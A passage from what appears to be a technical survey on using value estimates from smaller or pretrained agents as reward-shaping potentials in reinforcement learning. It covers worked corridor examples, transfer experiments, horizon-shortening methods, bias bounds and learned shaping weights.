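A difference in memory can produce the same gap. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) describes a navigation task in which the agent has to find a goal in a maze several times. It restarts from a random place each time, but the maze and the goal stay the same. Agents that can't remember the layout never score above 300, and an expert that remembers it scores considerably more. A critic trained alongside an agent without memory would base its estimates on the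 agent having to search the maze again after every restart, so it would put a low value on situations that an agent with memory could exploit. The paper compares the agents' scores, though, not their critics' estimates. In the extreme case, an agent that has never earned a reward values every state at zero, so a potential based on those values contains no information.

Overvaluation tends to come from the value network, which outputs a number for every state, including those the small agent never visited, where no experience has corrected the output. A large agent that explores more widely will reach some of these states. Suppose that the corridor has a dead end next to S, and that the potential is accurate everywhere else but gives the dead end a value of 2. Entering it earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9, staying there earns −0.2 per step, and going back to S earns −1.19. The round trip loses 0.17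 after discounting, so the optimal policy never enters. But a short-sighted learner would go in and stay, because leaving looks much worse than waiting. Setting terminal potentials to zero doesn't help, because the dead end isn't a terminal state.

Coarse inputs cause a different problem, because the small agent has to give the same value to states it can't tell apart. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, trained an agent on a version of Super Mario without enemies. Its state consisted of four yes-or-no facts: whether Mario could jump, whether he was on the ground, which way he faced and whether he could shoot. That makes 16 states. The full game added the position of the nearest enemy on a 21 by 21 grid, for a total of 7,072 states, so each old state corresponds to 442 new ones. Brys and colleagues transferred the agent's policy, not its values,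 but a value function from the same agent would give Mario the same value whether the field was empty or he was about to walk into an enemy.

The potential gives the agent no direction while it moves between merged states. If the small agent in the corridor couldn't distinguish S from M and valued both at 0.95, moving to M and staying at S would both earn −0.095. The potential can also mislead the agent when it steps from one merged group into another, because the new group's value is an average and the state the agent enters may be much worse.

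### The misordered estimate as a potential

The misordered estimate gives 0.9 to S, 0.2 to M and 0 to G, so it undervalues the one state that every successful route passes through. With a mixing weight of 1, it produces these rewards:

| Step | Task reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| S to M | 0 | −0.72 |
| Stay at S | 0 | −0.09 |
| M to G | 1 | 0.80 |
| Stay at M | 0 | −0.02 |
| M back to S | 0 | 0.61 |

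The immediate penalty for moving to M is eight times the penalty for staying at S. But the full return for walking to the goal is −0.72 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, while the full return for staying at S forever is −0.09/(1 − 0.9) = −0.9. Walking to the goal is better by 0.9, as it is without shaping, so the optimal policy is unchanged. An agent that considers only the next reward never leaves S, but adding up two rewards before choosing is enough to make it move to M.

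A learner that starts out misled can recover, but it wastes steps before it does. Suppose a Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.1, values that all start at zero and no random exploration, and breaks ties in favour of the step towards the goal. Without shaping, it would never waste a step. With the misordered potential, it reaches the goal in its first episode, but this lowers its value for leaving S. In the second episode it stays at S for 9 steps before moving becomes the better option again. It wastes 7 steps in the third episode and fewer in each one after that, and from the tenth episode onwards it goes straight to the goal. In total, it wastes 37 steps.

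The error would do more harm if the undervalued region were wider. The agent receives a penalty of 0.72 when it enters the region and gets the offsetting reward only when it leaves on the other side. If there were twenty undervalued states in a row instead of one, that reward would come twenty steps after the penalty, and the learner would have to propagate it back through all of them. A potential with this kind of error recreates the delayed reward that shaping was supposed to remove.

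### Values from smaller versions of a task

In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) ran an early test of whether values learned on small problems help with a large one. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) extended the work in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*. Their agent slides and rotates a rod in a square workspace with obstacles until the tip touches a target. Each action gives a reward of -1, and reaching the target gives 1,000. Five beacons send out signals that weaken with distance. In the main experiment, one beacon is always at the target and the other four are in random places.

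The agent first learned a table of values for a small workspace, 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units. It then fitted a formula that predicts those values from the strength of the five signals. The simplest version of the formula has six parameters. The formula then supplied the starting values for a new table in a new workspace of 40 by 40 units. For this kind of learner, that is equivalent to using the formula as a potential.

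Without the formula, the agent took more than 100,000 steps on average to reach the target for the first time, although the shortest route takes 69. Experience in one small workspace reduced this average to at most just over 70,000 steps, and experience in six reduced it to between 20,000 and 40,000. When three beacons surrounded the target in a triangle, experience in one small workspace reduced the average to about 25,000 steps or fewer. These are averages over 50 runs.

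The advantage lasted only for the first few episodes. The agents needed about as many episodes to settle on a good policy as an agent whose table entries all started at 500, and slightly more than one whose entries started at zero. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that the agents still had to unlearn some overly optimistic estimates after finding the target.

Another experiment tested what happens when the borrowed values are wrong. In the small workspaces a single beacon stood on the target, but in the large one it was moved part of the way towards a random point. The formula still helped when the beacon was moved less than half of the way. When the beacon's position was completely random, the agent took up to nearly four times as long to reach the target as an agent without borrowed values. The formula overvalued places near the beacon because none of the small workspaces had a strong signal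 far from the target, so it had learned to give every place with a strong signal a high value. If the beacon's position was at all related to the target's, the agents recovered after the first episode and, within a few more, overtook those that had started from scratch.

The rod experiment resembles small-to-large transfer in that the source tasks are smaller and a formula with a few parameters guides a learner that stores a separate value for every state and action. However, the agent used the same learning algorithm in both the small and large workspaces, and the reported savings don't count the steps it took in the small ones.

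A second experiment by Konidaris and colleagues does include the time spent training the source agents. In Keepaway, a simulated football game, keepers try to hold on to the ball while takers try to win it. The learner's input grows with the number of players, from 13 numbers for three keepers against two takers (3v2) to 19 for 4v3 and 25 for 5v4. The researchers trained agents on 3v2 and used the resulting value functions to shape new agents in the larger games. To make the inputs match, they gave the missing players values that put them out of play. The table gives simulated hours, averaged over 20 runs. For the larger game, it shows the time taken to reach a fixed standard of play.

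| Episodes of 3v2 | Hours of 3v2 | Hours of 4v3 | Total for 4v3 | Hours of 5v4 | Total for 5v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| 250 | 0.39 | 5.48 | 5.87 | 5.67 | 6.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 4.74 | 6.55 | 3.98 | 5.80 |
| 5,000 | 14.76 | 1.42 | 16.18 | 3.92 | 18.68 |

Well-trained source agents cut the learning time for 4v3 by almost three quarters, but training them took longer than learning 4v3 from scratch. For 5v4, a moderately trained source reduced total training time, including the source's, by 23 percent. So using a small agent's values can save training time overall if the large task is hard enough and the small agent's training stops early, though finding the best amount of source training meant trying six different amounts.

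Konidaris and colleagues also used 4v3 as a source for 5v4. After 1,000 episodes in the source game, agents with values from 3v2 needed 3.98 hours of 5v4, and those with values from 4v3 needed 6.04. The smaller game was the better source at every amount of training up to 2,000 episodes. After 5,000 episodes, the larger game was better, with agents needing 3.22 hours rather than 3.92. The likely reason is that agents learn the smaller game sooner but end up with values that fit 5v4 less well. Of the experiments here with borrowed values, this one comes closest to varying the size of the source, although the game changes along with the number of inputs.

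Another way to simplify a task is to merge its states. Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, describes a method that learns a shaped reward from a given set of abstractions, which group similar states and combine short actions into longer ones. Marthi reports significantly faster learning. The method resembles using the value function of a small agent with coarse inputs, and it has the same weakness, since states in the same group have the same abstract value. Someone also has to choose the groups. But the abstract problem comes from the same task, so a feature can't mean one thing in the source and something else in the target, as the moved beacon did.

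### When only the small agent's policy is available

Brys and colleagues wanted a method that works even if the source agent has no value function. Their shaping scheme starts from a reward of 1 when the new agent takes the action the old policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise. They converted this reward into a potential using the method Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed for arbitrary rewards. For comparison, they tested policy reuse, in which the new agent follows the old policy at first and gradually switches to its own.

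Brys and colleagues tested three pairs of tasks and averaged the results over 100 trials. In Mountain Car, the source agent learned the usual version, with one direction of travel, and the new agent learned a version with two. The source agent needed about 50 episodes to learn its task well. When it was stopped after 25, shaping the new agent's reward with the unfinished policy still made it learn faster than an agent without transfer, but policy reuse made it learn more slowly. With a policy from 100 episodes, reuse gave a large immediate gain that soon faded and later returned, while shaping gave a steadier improvement. In another pair, the source agent balanced a light pole and the new agent a heavy one. Shaping worked better when the source agent had trained for 25 episodes. When it had trained for 100, reuse worked better, and shaping needed about 600 episodes to catch up.

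This is useful evidence that a half-trained source can help, and in the Mario test the source even has far fewer states than the target. However, the source passed on a preference for certain actions, so the results provide little evidence about errors in a value function.

The theoretical claim by Brys and colleagues that their method has the guarantees of potential-based shaping is also doubtful, because Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in the proof behind the conversion. In Mario, with a well-trained source, the shaped agents ended up with significantly better policies than the unshaped ones. Brys and colleagues say this is possible because the agent's inputs leave out much of the game. Given the error in the proof, the converted reward may instead have changed what the agent was optimising, and imitating the old policy happened to improve the score.

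### Values from video and from large pretrained models

More recent experiments take the potential from a general source instead of a small agent. The CoinRun experiment by Edwards and Isbell partly fits this group because their method needs only recordings. They also fitted values to ten videos of people pouring liquid and to solved mazes of up to 20 by 20 cells. The values rose as expected in an unseen pouring video and around the goal in unseen 25 by 25 mazes. The maze result is encouraging for borrowing values from smaller tasks, but they trained no agent on the larger mazes.

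As they define it, their shaping reward, γV(s′) − V(s), unusually replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it. If the potential were zero at the coin, every policy would have the same return, so the incentive to reach the coin must come from a nonzero potential there or from a learner that doesn't look far ahead. Because the task's reward is left out, their result doesn't show what the same values would have added to it.

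Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, found that this kind of reward is not enough on its own. They trained robot arms with three sources of guidance: a policy to imitate, a signal for success and a potential. The potential was an existing value model, trained on large video datasets, that compares the current camera image with an image of the goal. The agents received a reward of 100 for success plus a shaping reward based on the potential. When the researchers removed the success reward, performance dropped sharply or learning failed. Their explanation was that shaping alone makes policies indistinguishable.

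The full system reached a 100 percent success rate on all eight simulated tasks, seven of them within 100,000 frames, and averaged 86 percent on five tasks with a real robot after at most an hour of learning per task. The potential accounts for only part of this performance. Without it, the agents needed more data, particularly for picking objects out of a bin, where the potential could correct a misleading policy. Ye and colleagues show this comparison in learning curves from three runs per task.

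They also considered starting the agent's critic from the value model and training it further. They rejected this because continued training tends to overwrite what the critic started with, while a frozen potential stays the same.

In 2026, Müller and Kudenko compared pairs of camera images using vision-language models with 8 or 16 billion parameters. These models are not small, but the experiments are relevant to misordered estimates because the researchers measured how often the model ranked two images correctly. Always picking the image in the same position would be right 49.5 percent of the time. The model's accuracy ranged from 48 percent for opening a drawer to 75 percent for opening a microwave. In the four tasks that used the larger model, it chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, regardless of which image came second.

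Even so, potentials from these rankings sped up learning in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the accuracy was no better than chance. In the button-pressing task, rankings that were only 59 percent accurate produced a potential that outperformed a hand-designed reward using information hidden from the agent. In Müller and Kudenko's door-opening test with mostly wrong labels, the shaped agents did worse than unshaped ones at first, as the corridor calculation would suggest, but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a wrong potential may still make the agent explore more of its surroundings. The extra exploration would help only where an unshaped agent hardly explores, so the benefit may not carry over to easier tasks.

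Müller and Kudenko also compared using an estimate as a potential with using it directly as a reward. For the direct version, they took an earlier method that learns a score from the same kind of image comparison and added the task's own reward to that score. This matched the potential-based version in two of five tasks and interfered with learning a good policy in the other three. Each result comes from only five runs, and the score isn't strictly a value function. But the comparison directly tests the same type of imperfect estimate, and the results favour using it as a potential.

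### Copying the small agent's policy instead

If the small agent has a policy, the large agent could learn from its actions instead of its values. Schmitt and colleagues call their version of this kickstarting. In every state the large agent visits, the training procedure adds a penalty to its ordinary loss:

−c Σ π_small(a | s) log π_large(a | s)

where the sum runs over the available actions and c sets the strength of the copying. The penalty is smallest when the two agents choose each action with the same probability.

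Borrowing a value function works if the large agent's state can be translated into an input for the small one and the values suit the rewards of the new task. The agents can have completely different actions. Copying a policy requires the agents to have the same actions or a mapping between them, but the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.

They also pass on different information. The evenly random agent in the corridor has a policy that is useless to copy, yet its values reward the two steps towards the goal and penalise every other step. Conversely, an agent can act well without an accurate critic, so one with a good policy might have a critic as bad as the misordered estimate.

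Schmitt and colleagues tested a small teacher with a large student on 30 three-dimensional games. The small network had 2 convolutional layers, which process images, and the large one had 15. The scores below are percentages of human performance, capped at 100 for each game and averaged over the three best agents in a group that trained in parallel.

| Agent | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
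|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Large student, c adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |
| Large student, c fixed at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Large student, c falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Large student, c falls from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

All the students were about as good as the teacher after a tenth of the training. Their later progress depended on c. With a fixed penalty, the student stopped improving near the teacher's level, and if the penalty faded too slowly, the student ended up slightly worse than an agent trained without a teacher. The student can surpass the teacher only if it stops copying early enough. Potential-based shaping doesn't need to be phased out, because it preserves the optimal policies.

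The comparison with training from scratch leaves out the teacher's 10 billion frames, so using a teacher saves training only if the teacher already exists. Schmitt and colleagues also gave the large student a large teacher, and it did better than with the small one. Of these experiments, this comes closest to changing only the teacher's size. But the large teacher also played better, so the result doesn't show whether size matters apart from skill.

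Students can learn more than their teacher's actions, even when the penalty concerns only actions. In the maze task, students with expert teachers learned to remember the layout, because they had to use what they had seen earlier to predict what an expert would do after a restart.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, studied a harder case, in which the student learns action values and has no separate policy to train. Their teacher had played each of ten Atari games for 400 million frames, and their student played each for 10 million. Kickstarting worked while the teacher was present, but the student's performance fell when the copying stopped and never surpassed the teacher's. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the copying had pushed the student's action values away from what the rewards alone would support.

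The paper's own method, QDagger, first trains the student on a million of the teacher's recorded steps, using both the copying penalty and the usual Q-learning loss. The student then learns from its own play while the penalty is gradually reduced to zero. This method therefore needs the teacher's recorded experience as well as its policy. The student surpassed the teacher in 75 percent of runs.

QDagger also worked with larger students. A network with 15 convolutional layers learned from a teacher with 3, overtook it within 5 million frames, and stayed ahead of an identical network without a teacher throughout 50 million frames of training. In a simulated humanoid running task, a student with a larger network than its teacher outperformed an agent trained from scratch. This lead lasted for the first 10 million steps, after which both reached about the same level. When Agarwal and colleagues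 kept the penalty constant in the Atari games, the student slightly surpassed the teacher and then stopped improving, much as in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment.

A teacher's score doesn't fully determine how much it helps a student. Agarwal and colleagues trained the same kind of student with two teachers that played about equally well but had different training histories, and the students' results differed. The usefulness of value functions probably varies in the same way, since two agents with equal scores may have visited different states and made different errors. None of these experiments gave one student a small agent's values and another student the same agent's policy, so they provide no direct evidence about which helps more.

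## Choosing how much weight to give the estimate

With a frozen potential, the mixing weight can't change which policies are optimal, so a poor choice only lengthens training. But the agent still tries to learn long-term value for itself, even if the estimate is already accurate. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) shortens the agent's horizon and uses the estimate for everything beyond it. This can make learning much faster, but the weight then affects what the agent learns as well as how fast.

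### Swapping the distant future for an estimate

The method has one setting, the horizon mix λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the original task and stores the state, action, task reward and next state.
2. The training procedure replaces each stored reward r with r + (1 − λ)γU(s′), where U is the borrowed value.
3. It updates the agent on these rewards, using a discount factor of λγ instead of γ.
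4. It raises λ and goes back to the first step.

At λ = 1 the borrowed value has no effect and the agent trains on the original task. At λ = 0 the agent maximises r + γU(s′) and ignores everything after the next step. In between, λ sets how far ahead the agent plans. By a common rule of thumb, this distance is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. With λ = 0.95 it falls to about 17.

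The new reward is a direct bonus with a weight of (1 − λ)γ. In the three-state corridor, λ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.45, more than four times the weight at which an agent with the accurate estimate stopped finishing the task. The shorter horizon prevents that failure here. Staying at M earns 0.45 per step, but with a discount of 0.45 this totals 0.45/(1 − 0.45) = 0.82, less than the reward of 1 for moving to the goal. At any λ, if a state's borrowed value is positive, an agent that stays there collects a total bonus smaller than that value.

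Bellman's equation for the changed task shows why:

Ṽ(s) = max over a of E[r + γ{(1 − λ)U(s′) + λṼ(s′)}]

This describes a game that stops after each step with probability 1 − λ. When it stops, the agent receives the borrowed value U of its current state as a final reward. If U is the optimal value function, that reward equals the expected return from continuing to play optimally, so the optimal policies are the same at every λ.

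### Potential-based shaping with a shorter horizon

Suppose that an agent receives the ordinary shaping reward γU(s′) − U(s) but learns with the smaller discount λγ. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

γU(s′) − U(s) = (1 − λ)γU(s′) + [λγU(s′) − U(s)]

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping with the learner's own discount, so it does not change the optimal policies. The other part is the bonus that Cheng and colleagues add. Their method therefore has the same optimal policies as potential-based shaping with a shorter horizon.

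Policy invariance is guaranteed only when λ = 1. At lower values, the agent keeps the extra bonus, as it does when shaping uses the wrong discount, and the task's own later rewards count for less. An accurate estimate makes up exactly for the reduced rewards, but an inaccurate one may change the best policy.

*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses the version with the full shaping reward. It starts from a reduced discount and changes it during training. A lower discount makes the agent rely more on the potential and less on its own value estimates. Cheng and colleagues prefer to leave out −U(s) because doing so keeps the agent's values on their original scale. If task rewards are between 0 and 1 and borrowed values are between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the values in the changed task also stay between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

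A short horizon also limits which learning algorithms will work. At λ = 0, an algorithm that maximised the return from the starting state alone would learn only the first action. The agent therefore has to play episodes of the usual length and learn to act well in every state it visits, as Q-learning does.

(The meaning of λ varies between papers. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) adapts the method to learning from a fixed set of recorded data and lets λ vary from state to state. There, a larger λ means more reliance on the estimate.)

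### The misordered estimate

The misordered estimate gives 0.9 to S and 0.2 to M. At S, an agent can either stay forever and collect a bonus of 0.81(1 − λ) on every step, or walk to the goal and collect a bonus of 0.18(1 − λ) for entering M, then the reward of 1. The table shows what each choice is worth from S.

| λ | Stay at S, either estimate | Walk to the goal, misordered estimate | Walk to the goal, accurate estimate |
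|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the misordered estimate, staying at S is the best policy when λ is below about 0.68, so more training in that range makes the agent more confident in the wrong choice. With ordinary potential-based shaping, the same estimate slowed the agent's learning but left the right policy optimal.

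The required λ depends on how much of the route the estimate gets wrong. If five undervalued states lay between S and the goal instead of one, and the estimate for S were still correct, λ would have to exceed about 0.85. The agent must look past the whole stretch of wrong estimates, and nobody knows in advance how long that stretch is, which is the argument for raising λ during training.

### Splitting the loss into regret and bias

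Cheng and colleagues split the return that a policy π loses, compared with an optimal policy, into two parts:

V⋆(s₀) − V(s₀) = regret + bias

Here V is the value of π in the original task and s₀ is the starting state. The regret is what π loses because it isn't optimal in the changed task, and the bias is what it loses because the changed task differs from the original. If Ṽ⋆ is the best achievable value in the changed task and Ṽ is the value of π there, then

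regret = λ[Ṽ⋆(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × E[Ṽ⋆(s) − Ṽ(s)]

bias = V⋆(s₀) − Ṽ⋆(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × E[U(s′) − Ṽ⋆(s′)]

The averages run over the states that π visits in the original task, with later visits discounted by γ.

In the corridor with the misordered estimate and λ = 0.5, staying at S is optimal in the changed task, so an agent that stays there has no regret and its whole loss of 0.9 is bias. The first term contributes 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, and the second contributes 4.5 × (0.90 − 0.74) = 0.74.

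A smaller λ makes the regret easier to remove, since a task with a short horizon takes fewer samples to learn, but it also allows more bias. Some bias may be worth accepting when training data is scarce, but not when there is plenty of it.

How large can the bias get? Suppose that, after adding the best constant, U differs from V⋆ by at most ε in any state. Cheng and colleagues then prove that

bias ≤ (1 − λγ)²ε/(1 − γ)²

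With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 35ε. The formula is loose, most obviously at λ = 1, where it gives ε although the bias is zero. An earlier line of the proof simplifies to a tighter bound, 2γ(1 − λ)ε/(1 − γ), which is about 10ε for the same settings and zero at λ = 1. Even under this bound, an error of 0.1 in the estimate could lower the return by about one unit.

Adding the same number to every borrowed value changes neither the regret nor the bias, provided the number is also added to terminal states, where training code usually fixes the value at zero. The sizes of the gaps between values do matter, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the relative ordering of the states does. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for S, 5 for M and 0 for G, which puts the states in the same order as the true values. At λ = 0.5, staying at M is then worth 4.1 and finishing is worth 1.

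### Why low estimates are safer

A bound based on the largest error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but they have different effects. Cheng and colleagues call an estimate improvable if, in every state,

max over a of E[r + γU(s′)] ≥ U(s)

An estimate U is improvable if looking one step ahead and taking the best action never gives a lower number than U itself. The exact value function of any policy meets this condition, because the best action is at least as good as the policy's average. If U is improvable, it never exceeds the best achievable value in the changed task. The second term of the bias then can't be positive, so the only remaining source of bias is underestimation along the path of an optimal policy.

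The misordered estimate fails this test at S, where the best look-ahead gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, less than the estimate of 0.9. Reducing the estimate for S to 0.18 would make it improvable. At every λ, moving to M would then look at least slightly better than staying, so the agent would always take the right route. The agent would do better even though the correct value for S is 0.9, which makes 0.18 far too low and leaves the estimate wrong in two states instead of one.

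Underestimates can still mislead the large agent. In the earlier example with a ledge next to S, an evenly random agent undervalued the ledge because it rarely got across. With that agent's exact values, which are improvable, the large agent takes the ledge only once λ reaches about 0.29. This threshold is much lower than 0.68, partly because the values rise as soon as the agent is on the ledge.

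A trained critic only approximates a value function, so it may not be improvable, especially in states the small agent never visited. Pessimistic methods address this by lowering estimates that the data doesn't support. Cheng and colleagues prove that a suitable form of pessimism makes an estimate improvable. They also tried a simple version that used a second network to identify unfamiliar states and assigned those states the lowest return in the data. It did slightly better than the ordinary estimate on one simulated robot and worse on two others. This version doesn't satisfy the conditions of their proof, so the results are weak evidence about the theory, but they suggest that crude pessimism isn't enough.

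Another of their examples is a chain of ten states, where the agent starts in the third. A small reward lies close by on the left. The optimal policy goes right, past a penalty, to rewards that are worth more in total. Cheng and colleagues compared two borrowed value functions:

- The first belonged to a short-sighted policy, which takes the nearby reward. With these values and λ = 0.5, the new agent didn't find the optimal policy.
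- The second belonged to a policy that moves at random. It earns less than the short-sighted policy from the starting state, but with its values the new agent could reach the optimal return at λ = 0.5 or lower.

The random policy sometimes gets past the penalty, so its values reflect the rewards beyond it. The short-sighted policy turns back, so its values for the states before the penalty don't reflect those rewards. The small agent's score is therefore a poor guide to how much weight to give its values when training the large agent.

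### Tests on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. For four of the tasks, they first trained an agent for 200 rounds and saved its policy every four rounds, giving 50 policies that ranged from beginner to fully trained. They ran these policies to record about 500,000 steps of behaviour, then trained a network to predict the returns in the recordings. They used the network's output as the borrowed value for new agents, which also started by imitating the recorded actions. The 50 policies came from the same kind of agent as the new ones, so the experiment doesn't vary the agent's size.

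Over 30 runs per method, agents with the borrowed values generally learned much faster than agents that used only imitation. The gain varied by robot. It was minor on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and on Swimmer the agents with the borrowed values may have settled on a worse policy. Shortening the horizon without the borrowed values didn't help, so the estimate itself contributed to the gain.

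In a fifth task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 on every step until it did. The researchers wrote the estimate by hand, using the distance to the target. Agents with no estimate struggled, and so did agents that used the estimate for potential-based shaping. Agents with a shortened horizon soon reached the best performance.

The tuned settings show how much of the original task the agents gave up:

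| Task | Discount γ | Initial λ | Later change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with sparse reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | Almost none |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 0.95 | Almost none |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | Almost none |
| Swimmer | 0.999 | 0.95 | Rose to 1 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.9 | Rose to 1 |

In three of the five tasks, the best schedule hardly raised λ, so those agents were still training on the changed task at the end, and its optimal policies were not guaranteed to be optimal for the original task. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, a λ of 0.95 shortens the horizon from about 1,000 steps to about 20. When the researchers tried other constant values there, performance dropped once λ exceeded 0.98. They report that constants between 0.95 and 0.98 worked well in general, though they were not always the best choice.

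Plain potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping at all. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this was because the shaping changed the scale of the rewards and values, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive, and because the algorithm kept its original planning horizon when it could have used a shorter one. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison favours their own method. They tried 120 settings of the λ schedule for each task and describe no similar search for the potential's weight or offset. Müller and Kudenko's experiments showed that the wrong offset alone can stop an agent from learning. The results also leave out the training needed to produce the 50 source policies.

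### Fading the weight of a potential

A builder who wants to keep the optimal policies throughout can use a potential at the full discount and reduce its weight over time. The weighted potential wU then changes during training, so the rule for changing potentials applies, and the shaping reward has to be

γwₜ₊₁U(s′) − wₜU(s)

where wₜ is the weight when the agent arrived in s. If a program uses the same weight for both terms, the agent keeps a small bonus, roughly the drop in the weight times the borrowed value. When the weight falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps, that amounts to a direct bonus with a weight of about 0.001, far below the corridor's threshold of 0.1. Changing the weight only between episodes removes even this.

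Fading the weight on a fixed timetable is easiest to justify, because a weight that depends on the learner's progress weakens the guarantee, as does any potential that depends on the learner. Bahrpeyma describes how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning as unresolved, so there is no theoretical rule for how fast to fade the weight.

Fading w also makes the critic's estimates slightly wrong at each change, because a shaped agent's critic learns V − wU. The program can correct this exactly by multiplying the drop in w by U(s) and adding the result to the critic's output. Otherwise the critic has to learn the part of V that wU no longer supplies, which is a reason to leave a harmless potential in place.

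### When the agent supplies its own potential

Bootstrapped reward shaping, the method of Adamczyk and colleagues mentioned earlier, shows why the source of a potential affects the weights it allows. It needs no small agent, because the potential is the agent's own current estimate multiplied by a weight η:

Φ(s) = η max over a of Q(s, a)

Suppose the agent replaces each table entry with its full target. Because the potential also comes from the table, the target is

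r − η max over a of Q(s, a) + γ(1 + η) E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

If the current value of s is too low by d and that of s′ is too high by d, the first error raises the target by ηd and the second by γ(1 + η)d. The proof of convergence requires errors to shrink with every update, even in this worst case, so η + γ(1 + η) must be below 1. A positive η must therefore be below the limit mentioned earlier, (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. With the same γ and η = 2, the error could grow almost fivefold in a single update.

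A frozen potential has no such limit. Its shaping reward, w[γU(s′) − U(s)], doesn't depend on the agent's current estimates, so it can't pass on their errors. An error of d in the table changes the target by at most γd, exactly as it does without shaping. Each full update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 0.99, whether w is 1 or 50. A very large weight can still make learning noisy or slow, but it doesn't create this feedback.

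Yet the weight that worked best on Atari games, where γ was 0.99, was about 2, which is about 400 times the proven limit. Such a large weight can work partly because the proof assumes that each update fully replaces the old estimates, while deep learning changes them in small steps. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for an algorithm that learns only state values, their shaping gives the same updates as training without shaping but with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by 1 + η. At η = 2, this is three times the learning rate and a third of the reward, which can be stable if the original learning rate is small. The equivalence is only a rough guide to the DQN agents in the Atari tests, because they learned action values, which adds another term to the updates.

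The weight also means something different here, because shaping lowers the agent's values, which set the potential. If training settles, a weight of η gives a potential of η/(1 + η) times the optimal value. A weight of 2 therefore gives about 0.67V⋆, and even a weight of 10 gives only about 0.91V⋆. The Atari result is therefore not a reason to double a frozen value function.

With the best of six weights for each game, scores improved by more than 10 percent in 21 of the 40 games and more than doubled in five. Scores fell in six games. The median score rose from 45 to 60 percent of human performance. Each setting had only five runs. In a small grid with γ = 0.8, where the researchers could compute the values exactly, the best weight was about three times the proven limit and training needed roughly 20 percent fewer updates. The gain on the Hopper robot may have been due to chance, and there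 was no significant gain on Humanoid.

The method can't replace the smaller agent's value function when rewards are rare, because an agent whose own estimates are all zero gets no guidance from them until it finds the reward some other way.

### Learning the weight during training

Cheng and colleagues name automatic tuning of λ to suit the quality of the estimate as an important next step. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, had already tried something similar for ordinary additive rewards. Their agent trains on

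r + z(s, a)f(s, a)

where f is any given shaping reward and z is a weight that the program learns, possibly with a different value for each state and action. For a borrowed value, f could be the direct bonus or the potential-based reward.

The program solves two problems in turn. The policy learns to maximise the combined reward, and the weights change so that the resulting policy earns more of the task reward alone. The second part is difficult because the weights affect the task reward only through what the policy learns. Hu and colleagues approximate this effect in three ways:

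- The policy receives the weights as an extra input, so the program can calculate how a different weight would change the chosen actions.
- The program works out how the weights influenced the most recent policy update. If the shaping reward pushed the policy in a direction that also increases the task reward, its weight rises, and if the two conflict, the weight falls.
- A more elaborate version of the second method also tracks the influence of the weights through all earlier updates.

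They tested these methods with PPO on a pole-balancing task, averaging results over 20 runs. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and the best possible result was 200 steps without a fall. The helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. With continuous actions, the second and third methods raised the average weight from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8, respectively. With two actions, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, and all the agents with shaping came close to 200.

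The more important test used a harmful shaping reward, which penalised the agent by 0.1 for reducing the lean. Agents that added it directly to the task reward did badly throughout, as did agents that used the conversion Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed. With continuous actions, the first learned-weight method reached about 130 steps and the other two about 180. The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. A potential-based reward can't make the wrong policy optimal in this way, but its weight won't change sign unless somebody changes it.

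One learned weight for the whole task did better than all three methods when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The separate weights did better when the reward was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left. A small agent's value estimates are probably more like this mixed reward, since they tend to be good in familiar states and poor elsewhere. But separate weights take longer to learn, and a single weight may be enough if the main problem is the overall scale of the values.

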